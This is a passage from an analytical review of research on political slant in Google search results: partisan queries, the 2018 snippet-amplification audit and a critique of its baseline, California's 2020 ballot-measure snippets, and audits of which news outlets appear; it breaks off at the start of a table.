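Researchers without access to search logs can run a survey. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, picked the Senate races in California, Ohio and Texas. Two weeks before the vote, they recruited people in those states through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each person for five searches they would use to find out about one named candidate. They excluded 369 people who called themselves moderate or hadn't thought much about their politics, leaving 1,045 liberals and conservatives. They then discarded responses at random to make the two groups equal and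 merged queries that differed only in misspellings or word order, which left 1,878 different queries.

Liberals and conservatives searched somewhat differently. Trielli and Diakopoulos sorted the queries into 11 categories and found a statistically significant difference between the two groups for three of the six candidates. For Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat, conservatives asked more about her political background, while liberals asked more about her positions and her opponent. But over half of the queries in the balanced sample were just a candidate's name or a neutral description of the race, such as "california senate 2018".

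On the day before the election, a script ran all 1,878 queries on Google from a browser with no search history and saved the ten links on each first page. To compare the groups, Trielli and Diakopoulos used the overlap coefficient:

overlap = items that both groups have / items in the smaller group's list

For Feinstein, conservatives supplied 195 different queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, an overlap of 29 / 170 = 0.17. Those queries led to 1,056 different links for conservatives and 838 for liberals, with 365 in common, an overlap of 0.44. Across the six candidates, the average overlap was 0.171 for queries and 0.448 for links. Removing every query that both groups had used reduced the overlap in links by only 16%.

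The websites behind the links were even more alike. Trielli and Diakopoulos counted how often each site appeared for each group, and the two sets of counts had an average correlation of 0.985. Sites that appeared only for liberals made up 4.2% of what liberals would have seen, and the figure for conservatives was 6.0%. They call it a "mainstreaming effect" when people who search differently still get much the same sources.

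The finding about sources is convincing for this kind of search, but the comparison between 0.171 and 0.448 is weaker than it looks. People can ask the same question in different words, so a low overlap in queries doesn't show a large difference in what they wanted. Trielli and Diakopoulos also did not report how far two random groups of liberals would overlap. If that figure were also around 0.17, the low overlap would mostly reflect differences in phrasing, not politics. The high correlation depends heavily on a few big sites, since the top ten supplied 54% of the links for the average candidate. More than half of the smaller group's links never appeared for the other group, so the two sides would often have reached different pages on the same websites.

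Mainstreaming could happen without a Google policy to produce it. Trielli and Diakopoulos point out that only a limited number of websites have useful information about a given Senate candidate, and that Google may have quality standards that few sites meet. They also named the candidate in the question, so everyone was searching for the same person.

Left-leaning and right-leaning searches can diverge more when they are about issues. Van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues (2022), in *Searching differently?*, surveyed 1,994 people in the Netherlands on the theory that how people frame an issue in their minds shows up in the words they type. *It matters how you google it?* (2024) used automated browsers, some with a search history, to run Google queries on immigration and climate that earlier research had linked to political characteristics. The wording of the query substantially changed which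 sources appeared, but search history did not. This result is compatible with the mainstreaming effect if Google has a standard set of sources for a Senate candidate but not for immigration.

### Adding "Trump" or "Biden" to a topic

The simplest way to make a query partisan is to add a politician's name. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) took 57 debate topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments on controversial questions. In late September 2024, they searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for each topic by itself, with "Biden" added as the left-leaning version, and with "Trump" added as the right-leaning version. They analysed the top 20 results.

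Poudel and Weninger used a language model to measure how much the headlines differed in meaning. Headlines on Bing and DuckDuckGo became more varied when a query included a politician's name, while the variety on Google stayed fairly stable.

They also scored the outlets, and two of the results appear to conflict. The paper reports that right-leaning queries returned more ideologically extreme sources than left-leaning or neutral queries did, but also that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning sources.

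Both statements are based on the same measure, the average political slant rating of outlets. Poudel and Weninger took ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which range from extreme left to extreme right, and converted them to a scale from −3 to 3. They compared the average score across search engines and query types, first with an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages. That test treats all results as independent, but results for the same query tend to resemble one another, so they then used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for this similarity.

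Models of this kind can show that one group's sources are, on average, to the left or right of another's, but not that they are more extreme, because scores on opposite sides cancel out. A page with one outlet at −3 and one at 3 averages 0, the same as a page with two outlets in the exact centre. To measure extremeness, Poudel and Weninger would have had to average the outlets' distances from zero.

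The two statements can both be true if the averages were already left of centre. For example, if the neutral queries averaged −0.5 and the "Trump" queries −0.8, the "Trump" results would be further left and further from the centre. But if the averages were right of centre, a shift to the left would normally bring them closer to the centre, and the statement about extreme sources would be wrong.

The first reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's third claim, that Google's sources were both to the left of those on Bing and DuckDuckGo and less biased. Both can be true only if the other two engines' sources averaged right of centre, and were further from it than Google's were in either direction. In that case, a modest shift to the left would have made the results on Bing and DuckDuckGo less extreme, and Poudel and Weninger found no sign that the effect of the query differed between engines.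 The evidence therefore supports the claim about direction but not the one about extremeness.

The shift to the left was also small. The type of query accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in source scores, calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The "Biden" queries did not differ significantly from the neutral ones.

Poudel and Weninger suggest that the search engines may be designed to balance the slant of the query, or that left-leaning outlets write a great deal about their opponents. The second explanation seems likelier. As they acknowledge, a topic with "Trump" added is a query about Trump, and it is weak evidence of the searcher's politics. In the Yahoo logs, queries about Republicans led to left-leaning blogs more often than queries about Democrats did. Biden had also dropped out of the presidential race two months earlier, so the two names were hardly equivalent. Testing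 the second explanation would require counting how many articles mentioning Trump each kind of outlet had published on each topic.

The pattern may also be specific to news searches. *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* (Bruns, 2026) describes an audit of Google and Bing in which Republican queries mostly returned right-leaning sources, although these sources were less visible in Google's news box.

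### What voters say they search for

In *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020) object to taking queries from politicians. They asked American voters on Mechanical Turk which searches they had made or would make before the 2018 midterms. They collected 2,526 phrases from 392 usable responses and compared these with partisan phrases supplied by Hu and colleagues. Only seven matched exactly: "early voting", "gun control", "illegal immigration", "voter turnout", "voter suppression", "russia investigation" and "election system". These accounted for 36 of the voters' searches, or 1.4%.

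The list they checked had 495 of the audit's 1,050 queries and none of the politicians' names. If the rest had matched at the same rate, all 1,050 would have produced about 15 matches, so the missing phrases probably don't change the conclusion.

Requiring an exact match is a bigger weakness. People phrase searches in so many ways that 84% of the queries in the voters' list appeared only once. If voters seldom match one another, a list of 495 phrases from any source would match few of their queries. The comparison therefore shows that the politicians' list is a poor sample of what voters type, but not that voters avoid partisan language. In fact, Mustafaraj and colleagues classed 31% of the voters' phrases as biased, and 69% of the voters supplied at least one such phrase. They counted any hint of a preference as bias, from "will Beto win" to "diane feinstein's age".

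Their stronger point is that voters search for many other things. Many of the searches were practical, such as "where can I vote", or about candidates the voter couldn't yet name, such as "policies of Alaskan candidates". Only 391 of the phrases named a candidate, and half of those added something specific, as in "elizabeth warren ancestry". Two-thirds of the voters looked for shortcuts to a decision, such as a candidate's party, endorsements or standing in the polls.

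How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Hu and colleagues wanted a large number of political pages so that they could compare each snippet with its source, which they could do even if few people type "burdensome taxes". An audit meant to describe what voters see before an election has to use voters' own queries and account for how often people use each one. Neither survey could provide those frequencies.

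In a later audit, *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024) searched from 786 places across the United States before the 2022 midterms, using 161 queries about candidates, issues and how to vote. When Google showed a state, county or local government website, the site served a different area from the searcher's 71% of the time. Partisan queries can miss this serious fault in election information because it isn't partisan.

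### Widening the set with suggestions

Hu and colleagues answered part of the objection by also searching for the autocomplete suggestions that Google offered for each root query, which brought the total to 88,745 searches. Google draws its suggestions from real searches, so they add the public's wording to a list inspired by politicians. Some suggestions are unrelated to politics, but Hu and colleagues argue that these have little effect on the measurements because the pages they lead to seldom contain dictionary phrases.

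However, suggestions can't fully replace voters' own queries. They start from the root query, so the suggestions for "tax giveaway" are useful only if people search for something like "tax giveaway". Mustafaraj and colleagues also warn against relying on autocomplete alone because Google blocks some political suggestions. They found that small changes to the root could greatly change the suggestions. "Who is running" and "who's running" mean the same thing but had only one suggestion in common.

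Other public data has similar gaps. Perreault and colleagues first gathered popular searches from Google Trends and removed any that named politicians or places. The remaining list had too few partisan queries and too few general queries about candidates and issues, so they added more, mainly from the 2018 voter survey. Of their 161 queries, 74 came from Google Trends. A mixture like this is probably the best researchers can do without a search company's logs.

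### When a query finds its own words

Partisan queries also distort scores based on the wording of the results. A search for "death tax" brings up pages that contain that phrase, and each of those pages then scores as Republican. Those scores reflect the auditor's choice of query and are not evidence of slant in the search engine.

Hu and colleagues deal with the most obvious part of the problem by removing the query's words from the text before scoring it. But partisan phrases tend to occur together. An article that says "death tax" is also more likely to say "burdensome regulation", which is not removed. Scores based on the outlet have a similar problem, because conservative outlets are more likely to use the query phrase. A search engine that only matched words would therefore still return right-leaning pages for right-leaning queries.

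Testing a search engine with queries from its own logs is circular in another way. Yahoo's users could click only on the blogs that Yahoo showed them, so a query's leaning partly reflects Yahoo's ranking. If researchers used those queries to test Yahoo for slant, its ranking would affect both the queries' labels and the results they were testing.

One way round the problem is to test whether a search engine treats left-leaning and right-leaning queries alike. If left-leaning queries returned pages averaging −0.3 and right-leaning queries returned pages averaging 0.3, the results would match the slant of both sets equally. Averages of −0.4 and 0.1 would suggest a lean to the left, but only if the two sets of queries were equally partisan and equally well covered on the web. Even the most famous pair fails the first condition, since "death tax" is more strongly Republican than "estate tax"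 is Democratic.

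## The 2018 audit of Google's snippets

Auditors can avoid much of the trouble caused by unequally partisan queries by comparing each snippet's wording with that of the page it summarises. Hu and colleagues did this in October 2018 and found that more than half of the snippets they could score were more one-sided than the pages behind them. They concluded that Google's snippets generally amplify partisanship. The figures probably describe the on-screen wording fairly, but comparing a very short text with a long one could produce most of the effect by itself.

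Snippets can matter even to people who never click on a link. Hu and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which snippets took up much of users' attention on a results page. They also cite research finding that headlines can affect how people understand a news story even when they read all of it.

### How the audit scored snippets and pages

Hu and colleagues ran their 88,745 searches between 13 and 30 October 2018. They kept the ordinary text results and dropped maps, videos, images and links to Google's own sites. Then they downloaded every page the results linked to and paired each snippet with its page. They discarded 114,020 pairs in which the page had fewer than 300 characters, which left 820,795 pairs.

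They scored each snippet and each page in the same way:

1. Remove every word of the query from the text.
2. Find all the two-word phrases that are in the dictionary, then look for single dictionary words in what is left, so that no word counts twice.
3. Look up the cue score γ of each term, from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican).
4. Take the average. This is the text score, Γ.

Γ = sum of the cue scores / number of cues

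The audit divided by the number of cues rather than words because web pages are far longer than snippets and most of their words are not partisan. Dividing by all the words would always have given pages much lower scores than snippets.

Most terms in the dictionary are close to neutral, so Hu and colleagues used only the most partisan 10% on each side (6,654 terms in all). They then repeated the analysis with the top 15% (9,990 terms). They could score a pair only if the snippet and the page each contained at least one of these terms. With the shorter list, 137,067 pairs (16.7%) qualified, and with the longer one, 272,745 (33.2%) did. They also tried the top 5%, but it left too few pairs to analyse.

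The last step compares the snippet's score, Γs, with the page's score, Γw:

Δ = Γs − Γw, if the page leans right or scores exactly 0

Δ = Γw − Γs, if the page leans left

A positive Δ means the snippet leans further in the same direction as the page. Suppose a page has four cues: "burdensome regulation" (0.81), "illegal immigrant" (0.86), "Obamacare" (0.91) and "gun safety" (−0.85). The page scores 0.43. If the only cue in the snippet is "Obamacare", Δ is 0.91 − 0.43 = 0.48, and the snippet has amplified the page's lean. If the only cue is "gun safety", Δ is −0.85 − 0.43 = −1.28, and the snippet has flipped to the other side. A snippet can also weaken the page's lean without reversing it. Hu and colleagues counted any Δ between −0.1 and 0.1 as no change, because readers would probably not notice the difference.

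Δ measures how strongly a snippet leans, regardless of direction. A left-leaning page with a more left-leaning snippet raises the average just as much as a right-leaning page with a more right-leaning one. High values of Δ are therefore not evidence that Google favours one party.

### More than half of the scored snippets were amplified

Hu and colleagues found that 54–58% of snippets amplified the lean of the page, 19–24% flipped it, 3–4% weakened it and 14–23% left it unchanged, depending on which list of terms they used. The scores of snippets and pages were moderately correlated, at 0.50 with the longer list and 0.63 with the shorter one, so a snippet was a fair guide to the direction of its page's lean.

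The 54–58% figure applies only to pairs that had a score, so it describes snippets that already contained a strongly partisan term, and most snippets in the audit did not. As a share of all 820,795 pairs, amplified snippets were somewhere between 9% and 19%. Hu and colleagues had a good reason to leave out snippets without such terms, since their dictionary might have missed some partisan language and they didn't want to assume that a text without a match was neutral. But this also left out snippets that arguably tone the page down, such as one with no strongly partisan terms from a page that has thirty.

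Left-leaning and right-leaning queries gave almost the same results overall, with a few exceptions for particular topics:

| | Left-leaning queries | Right-leaning queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified, all topics | 54–59% | 55–58% |
| Flipped, all topics | 19–22% | 20–27% |
| Amplified, immigration | 61–67% | 27–46% |
| Amplified, money | 30–40% | 52–53% |

The average Δ differed between the two kinds of query by 0.02 with the longer list and 0.004 with the shorter one. Both differences were statistically significant because there were so many pairs, but they are too small to have any practical effect.

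Snippets were more one-sided than their pages by about the same amount for both kinds of query. This is the audit's most relevant result for anyone who suspects Google of working against conservatives. It isn't a complete answer, because Hu and colleagues did not report whether snippets as a whole were to the left or the right of their pages. To find that, they would need to average the plain difference, Γs − Γw, over all the pairs.

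The exceptions for immigration and money are hard to interpret. They go in opposite directions, so they don't show an overall lean. The figure for right-leaning immigration queries also changes by 19 percentage points when the list of terms changes, which suggests that it depends on few pairs or on a handful of influential terms. With 24 topics to compare, a couple of large gaps could also arise by chance.

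### Article openings, hidden text and 31 websites

Hu and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Google designed its system to amplify partisan language. They attribute the amplification to Google's tendency to take snippet text from the top of a page, where writers tend to put partisan language. News articles usually follow an "inverted pyramid", opening with the most important and specific material, which often includes a politician's own words.

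The audit supports the first half of this explanation. Hu and colleagues checked where the snippets appeared in the source pages and found that Google strongly favoured text near the beginning.

To test the second half, they compared each snippet with the first 5% of its page, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole page. As they included more of the page, the share of amplified snippets rose and the share of unchanged ones fell steeply. They suggest that milder terms lower down may dilute very partisan ones at the top, or that terms from one side may offset the other side's terms higher up. The second explanation seems more likely because they had already removed the mild terms from the dictionary.

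But the same pattern would appear if partisan cues were spread evenly down the page. The first 5% of a page has very few cues, and since snippets tend to come from there, the snippet will often contain those same cues, so the two scores match. Adding more text brings in more cues, and the page's score moves away from the snippet's. To show that openings are more partisan than the rest of an article, researchers would have to compare them with passages of the same length from lower down.

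Google also takes some snippets from a page's metadata, which visitors do not normally see. The metadata includes descriptions written for search engines and captions that stand in for images. When Hu and colleagues used the metadata instead of the visible text as the baseline, the share of amplified snippets fell from 54–58% to 38–48%. They suggest that Google may be copying phrases from the metadata, or that publishers may use more partisan language there.

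A third possible explanation is that the metadata contained fewer cues than the page (22–33 on average, compared with 30–52). A text with fewer cues tends to have a more extreme score, which leaves less room for the snippet to exceed it. None of the three explanations accounts for the rise in flipped snippets from 19–24% to 26–31%. A snippet copied from the metadata should usually lean the same way as the metadata.

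About 17% of the pages had more elaborate metadata, which labels items such as people, organisations and blog posts for computers. Google's snippets amplified the lean of 59–61% of these pages, only slightly more than the 54–58% for the others.

Hu and colleagues also looked for websites whose snippets consistently differed from their pages. They tested every site with more than 100 scored pairs, 235 sites with the longer list and 113 with the shorter one, and found 31 that differed significantly with both lists. These included CNN, Reuters, Forbes, the Washington Examiner, Twitter, YouTube and gop.gov, a site of the Republicans in Congress. They could not tell whether the differences came from the sites' layout or from publishers trying to make their search listings more eye-catching. They also did not report the direction or size of the differences, so readers cannot tell whether CNN's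 snippets were to the left or the right of its articles.

Some of the 31 sites have nothing to do with politics. Legacy.com, which publishes obituaries, accounted for 3,335 pairs, more than twice as many as CNN. The list also has two directories of doctors, a site where students rate their professors, and the Yellow Pages. These pages probably came up because other people have the same names as the politicians in the root queries. Thousands of pairs from these sites contained dictionary terms, though Hu and colleagues had expected irrelevant pages to contain few. A "partisan" word in an obituary or a doctor's profile isn't evidence of slant, and it is unclear how much of the main result comes from pages like these.

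### What a random extract would look like

The average snippet in the audit had one or two cues, while the average page had between 30 and 52. That difference alone can make snippets look more partisan than pages, even if nobody is selecting partisan text.

The following example is invented and does not come from the audit. A page has 20 right-leaning cues that each score 0.8 and 10 left-leaning cues that each score −0.8. Its text score is (16 − 8) / 30 = 0.27. Now suppose that the snippet contains exactly one of these cues, picked at random:

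| Cue in the snippet | Chance | Snippet's score | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 2 in 3 | 0.8 | +0.53 | Amplified |
| Left-leaning | 1 in 3 | −0.8 | −1.07 | Flipped |

A snippet picked at random would count as amplifying the page's lean two times out of three. It would never match the page's lean, because a snippet with one strong cue cannot score near 0.27. The dictionary makes this worse because the researchers had kept only terms from the two ends of the scale. In this example, a snippet with one cue from the page's majority side would count as amplified unless about 94% or more of the page's cues were on that side.

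The audit's results closely resemble this pattern, with two to three times as many amplified snippets as flipped ones. Picking one cue at random would give the same ratio if 70–75% of the cues on a typical page came from one side, which is plausible for a political article. A system designed to select partisan passages should produce many amplified snippets but few flipped ones, whereas about a fifth of the scored snippets in the audit flipped.

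The random model doesn't fit perfectly. If the snippet in the example had two cues, picked separately, it would contain one from each side 46% of the time, score 0 and count as weakened. In the audit, only 3–4% of snippets were weakened, probably because cues cluster. A sentence that says "illegal immigrant" tends to be followed by more language from the same side, and Hu and colleagues also note that the cues within a snippet usually lean the same way. A fair comparison would therefore have to pick whole passages at random rather than separate words.

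The average Δ would be a better guide than the percentages. In the one-cue example it is zero, because the rare flips are twice as large as the common amplifications. An average clearly above zero would suggest that snippets are more partisan than random extracts. Hu and colleagues compare the averages of different groups but don't give the overall average. Most of the negative values in the audit fell between −0.5 and −1.5. If the flips averaged −1, amplified snippets averaging only about 0.35 to 0.4 would cancel them out, which is quite possible.

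The test for individual websites, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, has a similar weakness. It ranks the differences between snippets and pages by size and checks whether the positive and negative ranks balance. Suppose every page on a site has nine right-leaning cues for each left-leaning one, again scoring 0.8 and −0.8. If each snippet contained one random cue, 90 snippets out of 100 would be to the right of their pages by 0.16, and 10 would be to the left by 1.44. The average difference would be zero, but the positive ranks would add up to 4,095 and the negative ones to 955, so the site would fail the test. Some of the 31 websites may therefore be on the list only because their pages are one-sided.

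Other researchers have had the same problem comparing texts or groups of different sizes. Gentzkow and colleagues cite research on residential segregation. If a city is half black and half white and people choose their homes at random, about half of all two-household blocks will contain only one group. Because small units look segregated by chance, some researchers compare the real city with a random allocation of its residents. Hu and colleagues made no such comparison for snippets.

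Length can also distort scores in the opposite direction. In *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model*, Perry and Benoit (2017) tried to place 55 members of the Irish parliament between government and opposition, using their speeches in a 1991 confidence debate. A standard classifier adds up the evidence from every word, so it gave longer speeches more extreme scores and classified nearly all the members with implausibly high confidence. Averaging over words, as a dictionary does, avoids that problem, but a few words can still strongly affect a short text's score. Perry and Benoit estimated the uncertainty in their own scores by resampling whole sentences, which would also suit snippets because it keeps clusters of partisan words together.

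Researchers could build a proper baseline without much difficulty. For each pair, they could take many random passages from the page, each as long as the snippet and with at least one cue, and score them the same way. If 56% of the random passages also amplified the page, the length of the snippet would explain the whole effect. They could then limit the random passages to those that contain the query's words, since Google has to pick something relevant, and after that to passages near the top of the page. Together, these steps would show how much of the effect comes from length, relevance and position.

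Until someone does this, the audit does not show that Google's system selects partisan text. It may, and the researchers' explanation about article openings could be right, but the published figures would look much the same if Google had picked passages at random.

This criticism does not undermine the finding about what readers see. Many of the snippets that contain partisan language use only one side's, even when the full article uses both, and a person who doesn't click through sees only the snippet. In about a fifth of the scored cases, the snippet's language belonged to the side opposite the article's overall lean. Whatever the cause, this is a good reason not to judge an article by its snippet.

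### Whether the scores match anything else

Hu and colleagues compared their page scores with existing ratings of whole websites, such as those from AllSides, and found no strong correlation. They say this is to be expected because the pages Google returned for their queries were not a representative sample of each site. That may be true, but the scores could also have reflected an article's subject more than its slant, and the audit has no other evidence to show which explanation is right. Having people read and label a few hundred of the pages would have helped.

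Hu and colleagues also did not test how readers react to snippets. People may not recognise all the terms as partisan, or may find some more partisan than the scores suggest. The idea that snippets leave readers with a more partisan impression is therefore a hypothesis, and the researchers call for experiments to test it. An earlier study found that people spent longer on a page when its reading level matched that of the snippet. The researchers take this as a hint that users may also be happiest when a snippet accurately reflects the page's politics.

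The program that extracted each page's text included menus and footers as well as the article. The researchers did not expect this to matter much, but a menu that lists an outlet's political topics could add the same cues to every page on the site. That would increase the number of cues on each page and, if they came from both sides, pull its score towards the centre, making the snippet look more extreme by comparison.

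Even if Google's snippets amplify partisanship, it isn't obvious what Google should do. Hu and colleagues point out that a partisan snippet can be useful because people can tell from it what kind of page they are about to open. Removing the partisan language could also make the summary less accurate. But readers may already learn enough from the website's name, and neutral wording might make them less likely to rely on what they already believe. Hu and colleagues raise the option of Google writing its own summaries instead of quoting from the page.

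### California's ballot measures in 2020

Snippets became a political issue in California's November 2020 election, which had 12 measures on the ballot. The Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, published an official guide with a neutral summary of each measure and the arguments for and against it. This guide was Google's top result for many searches. Kemp, a former cybersecurity executive, reported in *Google's Algorithmic Results are Putting Its Thumb on the Scale for California Voters* (2020) that the snippets often quoted the arguments instead of the summary, so the state seemed to be taking a side.

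Kemp found this for 7 of the 12 measures. The snippet for "Prop 14", on borrowing $5.5 billion for stem-cell and other medical research, gave the case in favour. For Proposition 15, on business property taxes, searching for "Prop 15" brought up the argument in favour, but searching for "Proposition 15" brought up the argument against. Putting quotation marks around the query sometimes changed which side appeared. Kemp did not accuse Google of doing this deliberately, and the reversals for Proposition 15 make that unlikely.

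The guide is a nearly perfect example of the random-extract problem. A page that gives both sides equal space is balanced, but almost any two lines from its arguments will be one-sided. Voters could therefore see a partisan message under the state's name even if Google favored neither side.

Website owners can prevent this by adding a "nosnippet" tag to a passage, which tells Google not to quote it. Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopedia of elections, had the same problem in September. After Kemp got in touch, it fixed the problem in early October by tagging about nine passages on each page. On 29 October the Secretary of State's office blocked nearly all the text on each page of its official guide, so the guide appeared in the results with no description. On 2 November, the day before the election, the tag disappeared from the page for Proposition 24, a privacy measure, and the argument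 against it came back as the snippet. For a while that evening the page would not open in a browser. The office had fixed both problems by about half past nine.

*Google Says So(S)* (Lurie, 2021) describes a systematic audit that began less than an hour after Kemp published his findings. For each of the 12 measures, an automated browser with no search history ran five versions of the query, such as "prop 15 explained" and "prop 15 yes or no", on four days between 28 October and election day. Lurie labelled each result by hand, using phrases such as "vote yes" and "no on". Across all websites, 79% of the results took no clear position.

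The Secretary of State's site appeared 230 times, and 24 of its snippets seemed to take a side, 18 supporting a measure and 6 opposing one. Of the 24, 21 appeared on the first day, when the site had 58 snippets in all (36%), and the other three appeared on 2 November. Lurie suspected that Google had adjusted its system after the first day, but a simpler explanation, based on Kemp's record, is that the state blocked the text on 29 October. The missing tag on 2 November probably accounts for the last three.

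Three times as many snippets supported a measure as opposed one, but this does not necessarily show political slant. The 24 snippets are not independent, since several came from similar searches for the same measure. If the guide printed the argument in favour first, Google's tendency to pick text near the top of a page would also produce more snippets in favour.

Yes on Prop 24, the campaign for Proposition 24, made a stronger accusation in *Google Algorithm Biased Voters to the Con Arguments on Prop 24*. It said the measure was the only one of the 12 propositions whose snippet gave the opponents' case. This would have been awkward for Google, because the measure regulated how companies like Google use personal data. However, Kemp had already recorded an opposing snippet for Proposition 15. Lurie found six opposing snippets and could not explain why as many as four were for Proposition 24,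 which also had two supporting snippets. But Google had not publicly opposed the measure, and some civil liberties groups thought it would help big technology companies, so it isn't clear which result Google would have wanted.

Lurie argues that "distortion" describes the problem better than "bias". If Google had shown equal numbers of supporting and opposing snippets, it would have been unbiased on average, but each snippet would still have misrepresented a neutral source. Similarly, if the 2018 audit's results turn out to be no different from random extracts, Google will not have favoured partisan text, but many readers will still have seen summaries more one-sided than the pages they came from.

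### Attempts to repeat the audit

Lurie first tried to use the method of Hu and colleagues in California but gave up because there was too little text about each measure to build a dictionary, and little of its language clearly belonged to the left or the right. A dictionary of national politicians' phrases would probably have missed any slant, because an argument about kidney dialysis clinics or property tax can be completely one-sided without using either party's slogans.

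As of 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the comparison of snippets with their pages. Hu and colleagues warned that they had looked at a single period and could not say whether the results would hold over time, so their percentages cannot be assumed to describe Google today. Later audits have examined the wording of results in other ways. Poudel and Weninger, for example, compared headlines with one another rather than with the articles.

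The closest later study is *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search*, by Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024). In June 2022, shortly before the Supreme Court overturned the national right to abortion, they surveyed 227 students at an American university about their views on abortion. The students wrote their own queries in response to prompts, including one about a doctor who was fired for performing an abortion, then searched Google and copied the results pages. For comparison, one prompt was about the benefits of washing chicken before cooking.

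Habib and colleagues used the kind of random benchmark that the 2018 audit lacked. They measured how much the snippets, titles and websites differed between students who opposed abortion and students who supported abortion rights, then repeated the measurement after shuffling the students into random groups 10,000 times. The real groups differed at least 16% more than the random ones on the abortion prompts, but no more on the chicken prompt. When the researchers ran the same queries from blank profiles in a laboratory, the students' attitudes still affected the results through the words they had chosen. *Searching for Affirmation* (2025), apparently the journal version of the study, describes this effect as consistent but smaller without personalisation.

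Habib and colleagues also scored titles and snippets by how closely their language was associated with the terms "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and found that students tended to see language associated with their own side. They concluded that Google reinforces people's existing beliefs. But the comparison shows only that the two groups saw different text. The pages behind the snippets were not scored, so a student who opposed abortion could have seen "pro-life" language because Google returned articles that used it throughout.

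## Which news outlets Google shows in US elections

Most audits of political search score the outlets that published the results rather than the wording of the results. Each rating covers a whole website, so researchers can grade millions of links from a list of a few thousand sites. Audits that use scores from media-rating companies have generally found more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets in Google's American news results. It is much harder to work out how much of that lean Google's ranking adds.

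### The two studies Google cites

Google cites studies by Stanford and The Economist as showing no political bias. Both covered American searches in 2018, and their findings are narrower than Google suggests.

For *Search Media and Elections*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019) at Stanford searched Google daily for every federal candidate's name in the six months before the 2018 midterms, collecting more than 4 million links. According to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*, the team set aside social media, campaign websites and encyclopedias, then scored the remaining sites by their audience. The scores came from Harvard researchers, who had sorted about 44,000 Twitter users into likely liberals and likely conservatives and looked at which sites each group shared.

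Most of the sources were centrist, with a slight lean to the centre-left, though there were also clusters of highly partisan sites on the left and especially on the right. The pattern was much the same for Republican and Democratic candidates, but results for incumbents were far less partisan than those for challengers. This fits political scientists' finding that incumbents take more moderate positions.

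Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, concluded that Google's algorithm "is not biased along political lines, but instead emphasizes authoritative sources". The study supports the first part of his conclusion only in the sense that Google treated the two parties' candidates alike. A search engine that showed only left-leaning newspapers would also treat them alike. The team would have needed to know which outlets had written about each candidate to find out whether liberal and conservative outlets had an equal chance of appearing. As for the second part of his conclusion, the partisanship scores don't measure authority.

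The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* describes a 2019 test that did have a baseline. Its journalists searched the News tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links. For the baseline, they predicted each site's share of the links for each term from its popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, and its reputation for accuracy. They measured reputation using fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes and a poll on how much Americans trusted 37 news sources.

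The Economist found no trend of left-wing sites getting more links than its model predicted and right-wing sites getting fewer, as would be expected if Google favoured the left. The model predicted that the New York Times would get 9.2% of the links and Fox News 2.6%. Fox News reported that the actual shares were 7.7% and 3.2%. Most far-right sites got few links because they had poor trust scores, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site.

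Results for some search terms did lean left or right. The New York Times appeared more often than expected for "Trump", and Fox News appeared far more often than expected for "crime". The Economist attributes this to Google boosting viral stories. It says the most incendiary articles about Trump come from the left, while right-leaning sites run more gory crime stories.

The Economist warned that its study "does not prove Google is impartial", which is hard to reconcile with Google's use of it. If fact-checkers and Pulitzer judges are partisan, the study's predictions are partisan too. The way the model weighed reputation against popularity could also be a problem. If the journalists set those weights by fitting the model to Google's actual results, the predictions would have included any political preference that closely tracked reputation, and the test would not have detected it.

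### Members of Congress in 2020

In the largest of these audits, *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched daily for House members' names from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC, between September and December 2020. They saved 20.1 million results pages containing 302 million results.

Seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of the results, or about nine or ten of the roughly 15 on an average page. Google placed politicians' own social media, government pages and personal websites ahead of news outlets. Among news outlets, it placed local ones ahead of national ones and reliable ones ahead of unreliable ones.

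Wan and colleagues found no significant difference in the partisanship of the results between Democratic and Republican members across 20 million pages. Pages for the same member were similar wherever the search came from, so the effective sample is closer to a few hundred politicians than to millions of independent tests. A handful of sites also dominated the results for everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear.

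The arrangement probably helps sitting politicians of both parties, because a voter who looks one up will mostly find pages that the politician controls. Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Search bias quantification*, that Google's results during the 2016 presidential primaries were more favourable to the candidates than Twitter's, mainly because Google ranked the candidates' own websites and profiles highly.

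### Google and Bing before the 2024 election

*Search engines in polarized media environment* looked more closely at news outlets, using 12 queries on Google and Bing. Four were neutral, such as "elections united states", three named Donald Trump or JD Vance, and five named Joe Biden, Kamala Harris or Tim Walz. Automated browsers ran the searches from three American cities in monthly rounds between June and October 2024, then from six locations almost every day from 23 October to 10 November. Altogether they saved 305,901 results.

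News organisations supplied more of the results than any other kind of source. According to Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, roughly half of the news sources leaned left and between 15% and 35% leaned right, depending on the query and the search engine. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten most frequent.

Right-leaning outlets were a minority for every type of query. They were more common after Republican queries than after neutral ones, and the researchers measured the difference with odds ratios.

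An odds ratio above 1 means a kind of outlet was more likely to appear than after a neutral query, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely. Suppose 15% of the news sources for a neutral query lean right, so the odds are 15 to 85. An odds ratio of 1.66 would raise that share to about 23%, and a ratio of 3.13 to about 36%. The table lists the monthly figure first and the daily figure second, with a dash where the effect was not statistically significant.

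| Where the outlet appeared | Left-leaning outlet, Democratic query | Left-leaning outlet, Republican query | Right-leaning outlet, Republican query |
|---|---|---|---|
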